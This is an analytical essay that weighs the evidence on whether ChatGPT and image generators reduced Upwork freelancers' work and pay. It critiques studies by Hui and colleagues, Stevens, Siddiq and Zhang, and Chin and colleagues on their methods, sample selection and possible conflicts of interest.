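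Evidence from before ChatGPT cannot settle whether clients replaced freelancers with other kinds of hiring, because ChatGPT may have changed how well those alternatives work. A small firm that had nobody to write its newsletter in 2017 may have had an office manager who could write it with ChatGPT in 2023. If the manager took over the newsletter, the firm both used AI and moved the work in-house. Freelancers can also take existing clients off the platform. Upwork discourages this by withdrawing badges for six months from freelancers who accept outside payments, but when a writer does it anyway, their Upwork record shows only a lack of new jobs.

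### Where clients' money went

Clients' spending can show more directly whether they simply switched marketplaces. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software and employs Stevens as director of applied sciences. The study follows firms that bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022. It compares their total spending on seven marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, with their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

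The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 0 to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid freelancers through these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. These results suggest that clients did not simply switch marketplaces, because moving from Upwork to Fiverr or Toptal would have left the combined share about the same.

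Stevens's figures are weaker evidence that AI took the freelancers' place. Stevens selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped by 2025 even without AI. The sample has no firms that started buying later to offset them. The fall in the marketplaces' share of spending also partly reflects growth in other spending. Spending on the marketplaces began to shrink in dollars only around the third quarter of 2024, well after the period that Hui and colleagues studied. And the share of spending on AI rose by more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI money can't have come from freelance budgets.

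For better evidence of causation, Stevens compared the firms that relied most heavily on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 with those that relied on them least. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users' marketplace share had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users', and their AI share had risen by 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that the heaviest users spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, compared with 30 cents in the next group. The 3-cent figure doesn't quite match the changes in share, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about 0.05, or 5 cents per dollar.

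The larger problem is that a firm with one big freelance project in spring 2022 would count as a heavy user and then cut back when the project ended, with or without AI. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users had spent significantly more in late 2021, so their share was already falling before ChatGPT appeared.

Stevens left out AI products from Google, Meta and Microsoft because payments for them are hard to identify, and didn't examine whether the firms hired freelancers directly or put writers on the payroll. The results therefore make a move to rival marketplaces a less likely alternative explanation, but they don't rule out direct hiring. In the summary *AI's first substitution*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, presents the shift as the first sign of displacement but cautions that "micro substitution doesn't imply macro job loss".

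### From Upwork to ordinary employment

Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to traditional jobs. Upwork is a good place to detect an early effect because its tasks are short and separate, but this also makes it unrepresentative.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou extrapolate to Upwork as a whole, estimating that the platform could lose about $34 million a year, or roughly 5% of its 2023 revenue of $689 million. The calculation assumes that every occupation would lose as much as writing did in the first five months, although the paper describes the result as the loss if AI could substitute for all jobs on the platform. If AI could do every job, the loss would presumably be far larger. The calculation also treats the transformed income estimate as a percentage. Upwork's revenue grew by 11% in 2023, though it might have grown faster without AI. Hui, Reshef and Zhou note that their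 figure could be too low if AI spreads to more work, or too high if freelancers who specialise in AI bring in new business.

Studies of ordinary employment have found mixed results. In *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that online demand fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Among US companies that adopted AI, hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, while effects in Denmark were below 1%. Stevens cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which found that employment fell sharply for young workers in exposed occupations but stayed broadly stable for experienced ones. Stevens also cites research on US states and industries, which found that employment and wages rose in more exposed sectors relative to others. In March 2026, the Upjohn Institute's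 grant notice *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* still described the evidence on AI and the labour market as limited.

The payroll results also differ from the Upwork study on who loses. Hui and colleagues suggest that top freelancers lost most, while in the payroll data the losses are among beginners. A firm that wants to keep its experienced staff can respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, but a client on Upwork has no staff to keep and saves most by replacing the most expensive freelancer. Even if both findings are right, the Upwork results are a poor guide to which employees are at risk.

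## What a few months can say about later years

Hui and colleagues' data end in April 2023, so their estimates for writers cover only five months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 model came out in March 2023 and could have affected only the last few weeks. Their Brookings article refers to the first six to eight months after the releases. That period fits the image generators, whose monthly chart extends to at least October 2022, but not ChatGPT.

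### What five months can capture

Clients can react to a chatbot quickly. Someone who needs a product description can try ChatGPT, like the result and never post the job. Other changes take longer. A copywriter who wants to move into video editing has to learn the trade and then collect reviews that persuade clients to hire her. Clients may give AI harder work once better models appear. Lower prices can also increase demand. If writers use AI to halve their prices and clients order three times as many articles, writers earn 50% more in total. But few firms would triple their orders within weeks.

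Some of these slower changes would add to writers' losses and others would reverse them, so losses in later years could be larger or smaller than the five-month estimate. Freelancers may also be slower than clients to leave a shrinking field. Liu and colleagues found that both the supply of freelance work and the demand for it fell in exposed submarkets after ChatGPT's release, but supply fell less, so the average job attracted more bids. If more writers leave later, those who stay could recover some income even if the lost clients never return.

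### What the authors expected

In the 2023 working paper, Hui and colleagues warned that the long-term implications "may be significantly different". The losses could grow as AI spread to more occupations, or AI could become a tool that helped workers. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, they leaned towards pessimism, speculating that substitution "could be even more pronounced in the long run" and pointing to GPT-4 as progress made since they wrote the paper.

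In the 2024 article, Hui and colleagues expect the technology to improve and reach occupations it did not affect at first, and say their estimates "thus suggest" that the effects could grow. But they also say that firms may reorganise around AI, that workers may change jobs or learn new skills, and that cheaper work in one industry can help another. Their example of the last is a 2019 study of eBay by Erik Brynjolfsson, Hui and Meng Liu, in which machine translation increased international trade for small businesses while possibly lowering translators' earnings.

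By 2025 the authors were more definite. They write in the Brookings article that the declines "continue to grow", and conjecture that the trends will persist and may accelerate, though they add that earlier technologies often brought gains later, through retraining and new kinds of work. But they had no newer Upwork data, so "continue to grow" describes what happened up to April 2023.

### Do growing losses predict larger ones?

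The conjecture rests partly on the monthly charts, in which the losses grow after each release. We would expect this if clients discovered ChatGPT gradually, but it is little evidence of where the growth ends. Suppose one client in ten eventually stops hiring writers, some each month for a year. The loss grows every month and then stops at 10%. For the first five months, the chart could look the same as it would if the loss kept growing for a decade.

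The loss of jobs can't have kept growing at the same pace for long. If it grew by the same amount each month, starting from zero, an average loss of 0.020 over five months means it grew by about 0.0067 a month. The average freelancer's monthly jobs come to at most about 0.26 on the same transformed scale. At that pace, a writer with an average amount of work would have had none left by early 2026, but clients were still posting writing jobs on Upwork then.

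Pay for jobs that began in March or April 2023 is also probably incomplete, which distorts the last months of the income chart if writing jobs run longer or shorter than other jobs. The number of jobs doesn't depend on when the pay arrives, so the growing loss of jobs is better evidence than the growing loss of income.

The image generators offer a rough check on whether losses grow with time, because the study follows image workers for longer after the tools' release than it follows writers. In the working paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou suggested that top image workers might have had larger losses because people had more time to adopt the tools. But in the published version, the average losses for image workers and writers are almost identical. The tools and occupations differ, so this doesn't show that the losses had stopped growing, but it gives no support to the idea that more time brings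 larger losses.

### Upwork freelancers up to 2026

Later data are a better test. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026 and counted each person's new contracts in each of the 21 quarters, including quarters with none.

Siddiq and Zhang didn't divide occupations into treated and comparison groups. They gave each freelancer an exposure score based on the job category in the person's profile. The score comes from Eloundou and colleagues and is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could help someone finish in half the time or less, at the same quality. Translation has the highest score, at 0.8, while most writing categories score about 0.62 and audio production scores 0. The regression is

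log(1 + contractsᵢ_q) = β₀ + ρEᵢ + λPost_q + θ(Eᵢ × Post_q) + uᵢ_q

where i is the freelancer and q the quarter. Eᵢ is the exposure score divided by 0.8, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and Post_q equals 1 from the last quarter of 2022. θ is therefore the extra change in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one.

The estimate of θ is −0.0725 (standard error 0.0117), which Siddiq and Zhang convert to a 7.0% fall in contracts. For the last four quarters alone, the estimate is −0.1006 (standard error 0.0146), or a 9.6% fall. Every freelancer appears in every quarter, so the overall estimate is a simple average over the 14 quarters, which implies an average of about −0.061 for the first ten.

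The loss therefore lasted for more than three years and was larger at the end. This supports the authors' conjecture that the trend would persist, but not their conjecture that it would accelerate. The loss was about 1.6 times as large in the last four quarters as in the ten before them, whereas steady growth from zero since the release would have made it about two and a half times as large.

Even this growth may not all come from AI. The sample includes only people with at least one contract in 2022, and any such group loses work over time as people move on to other things. If translators and writers usually give up freelancing sooner than engineers do, the gap between them would widen every year even without ChatGPT.

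Siddiq and Zhang found no significant difference in trends before the release (p = 0.30), and the typical gap in those quarters was about 25% of the later effect. But everyone in the sample was still active in 2022, so the earlier quarters can't show how quickly people in each group would have become inactive afterwards.

The sample also leaves out everyone whose profile was no longer visible in March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The job categories date from 2026 too, so a translator who had become a programmer by then counts as a programmer. Siddiq and Zhang argue that such moves make their estimate too small. That is true if the people who moved kept losing work, but if they did better than those who stayed, the estimate is too large, for the same reason as in the study by Hui and colleagues.

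AI is also used in fields at the unexposed end of the scale. Graphic design scores 0 and illustration 0.05 because the score covers only language models. Most software development also scores 0.05, although Demirci and colleagues found a large fall in programming posts. If AI reduced work in these fields, the comparison understates the loss in translation and writing.

Siddiq and Zhang's standard errors are probably too small as well, because the researchers treat each freelancer as independent evidence even though exposure varies only between job categories. Hui and colleagues avoided this by clustering their standard errors by occupation.

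### Why 7% is not more than three times 2%

The 2% figure for 2023 and the 7% figure for 2026 measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the loss grew.

| | Hui and colleagues | Siddiq and Zhang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period after release | December 2022 to April 2023 | October 2022 to March 2026 |
| Outcome | Jobs per month, inverse hyperbolic sine | Contracts per quarter, log(1 + x) |
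| Contrast | Writers against freelancers outside writing and image work | Most exposed category against an unexposed one |
| Freelancers | Profile visible in April 2023, at least one completed job | Profile visible in March 2026, at least one contract in 2022 |

The choice between months and quarters alone makes a large difference. Suppose a freelancer has one job in a quarter and loses it. In quarterly data, log(1 + x) falls by 0.69. In monthly data, the inverse hyperbolic sine falls by 0.88 in one month and does not change in the other two, so the average fall is 0.29, less than half the quarterly figure.

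Like the 2%, the 7.0% is not a true percentage, because 52% of the quarters in Siddiq and Zhang's data have no contracts. It is also the figure for translation. Writing has a lower score, for which the regression line implies a loss of about 5.4% over the whole period and 7.4% in the last four quarters. Both figures come from a line fitted to all categories, and Siddiq and Zhang don't estimate the loss for writers separately.

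### Did top freelancers go on losing more?

Siddiq and Zhang also revisited who loses most. They used each freelancer's profile, credentials and reputation to predict how much work that person would get, and split the sample in half by how much these raised predicted demand before ChatGPT. After the release, the gap in contracts between the top and bottom halves narrowed by 0.064 log points more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 0.109 more in the last four quarters. They interpret this as commoditisation, meaning clients see freelancers as more interchangeable and care less about their records.

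This agrees with the suggestion by Hui and colleagues that top freelancers lost most, but the evidence is still not strong, even with more than three years of data. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among job categories, 35% of the shuffles produced a change at least as large as the first figure, and 17% produced one as large as the second.

### What clients still post

Job posts give a more direct view of writing. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (November 2026) compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but about 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

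The starting point overlaps with the last months that Hui and colleagues studied, so most of this fall came after their data ended. The fall hadn't stopped by 2026. Chin and colleagues' figures for the following year imply that content writing's share of posts fell from about 1.8% to 1.3%, a drop of nearly a third.

The evidence for other kinds of work is mixed. Chin and colleagues divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, then checked which categories had gained or lost share on Upwork by late 2025. Of 63 categories, 43 fit a substitution pattern, in which categories more prominent in ChatGPT use than on Upwork lost share and less prominent ones gained it. Of the other 20, six gained share despite being more prominent in ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share despite being less prominent.

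If the two measures were unrelated, and as many categories gained share as lost it, about 32 categories would fit the pattern by chance. The arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern either. Both measures divide by the category's share in early 2023, so an unusually low share in those months would raise both and create the opposite pattern. But because shares add up to 100%, a category can gain share while its posts fall, as long as other posts fall faster.

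The pattern leaves much unexplained. Web development, for example, lost 2 percentage points of share between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, more than any other category, although it accounted for only about 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations. Coding tools other than ChatGPT may have taken over some of the work. In the model of Qiao and colleagues, that would mean web development had passed the point that translation and writing had reached by 2023. But mobile development gained 2.3 points over the same year, so clients may also have moved from websites to apps.

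Chin and colleagues present their results as descriptive and say that the two datasets are not directly matched. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI and freelancing go well together. The fall in content writing is more credible because it is awkward for Upwork.

### How freelancers responded

During the same period, freelancers also adapted in some of the ways that Hui and colleagues expected. In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) studied the jobs that freelancers bid for on a large platform. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, their data cover 312,143 freelancers, and those active before ChatGPT submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids for nearly a year after its release. Total contracts and earnings on the platform stayed about the same.

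A fall of that size can't all be a response to ChatGPT, because some established freelancers stop bidding every year. But it shows that freelancers' own behaviour can change within months. Writers in the Upwork study may therefore have lost some jobs because they didn't bid for them.

Yiu and colleagues found that freelancers facing weaker demand moved into other kinds of work or withdrew from the platform. Those facing more competitors were less likely to do either, but aimed for lower-value jobs. The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, instead emphasizes that freelancers more exposed to AI left their previous fields and bid for higher-value contracts, while highly skilled ones were less likely to make these changes. The two versions group freelancers differently, so both results could be right, but it remains unclear whether adaptation mostly led to better-paid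 work.

Demand for new services is easier to see. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher in AI-related posts than in other posts in the same category and month. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* reports an hourly premium of more than 40% for AI-related work and describes substitution as "limited and transitional". Content writing was still losing share in 2026, which doesn't look transitional. The premiums also don't show that displaced writers benefit, because AI-related projects may be larger, and the people who win them may have charged more before ChatGPT.
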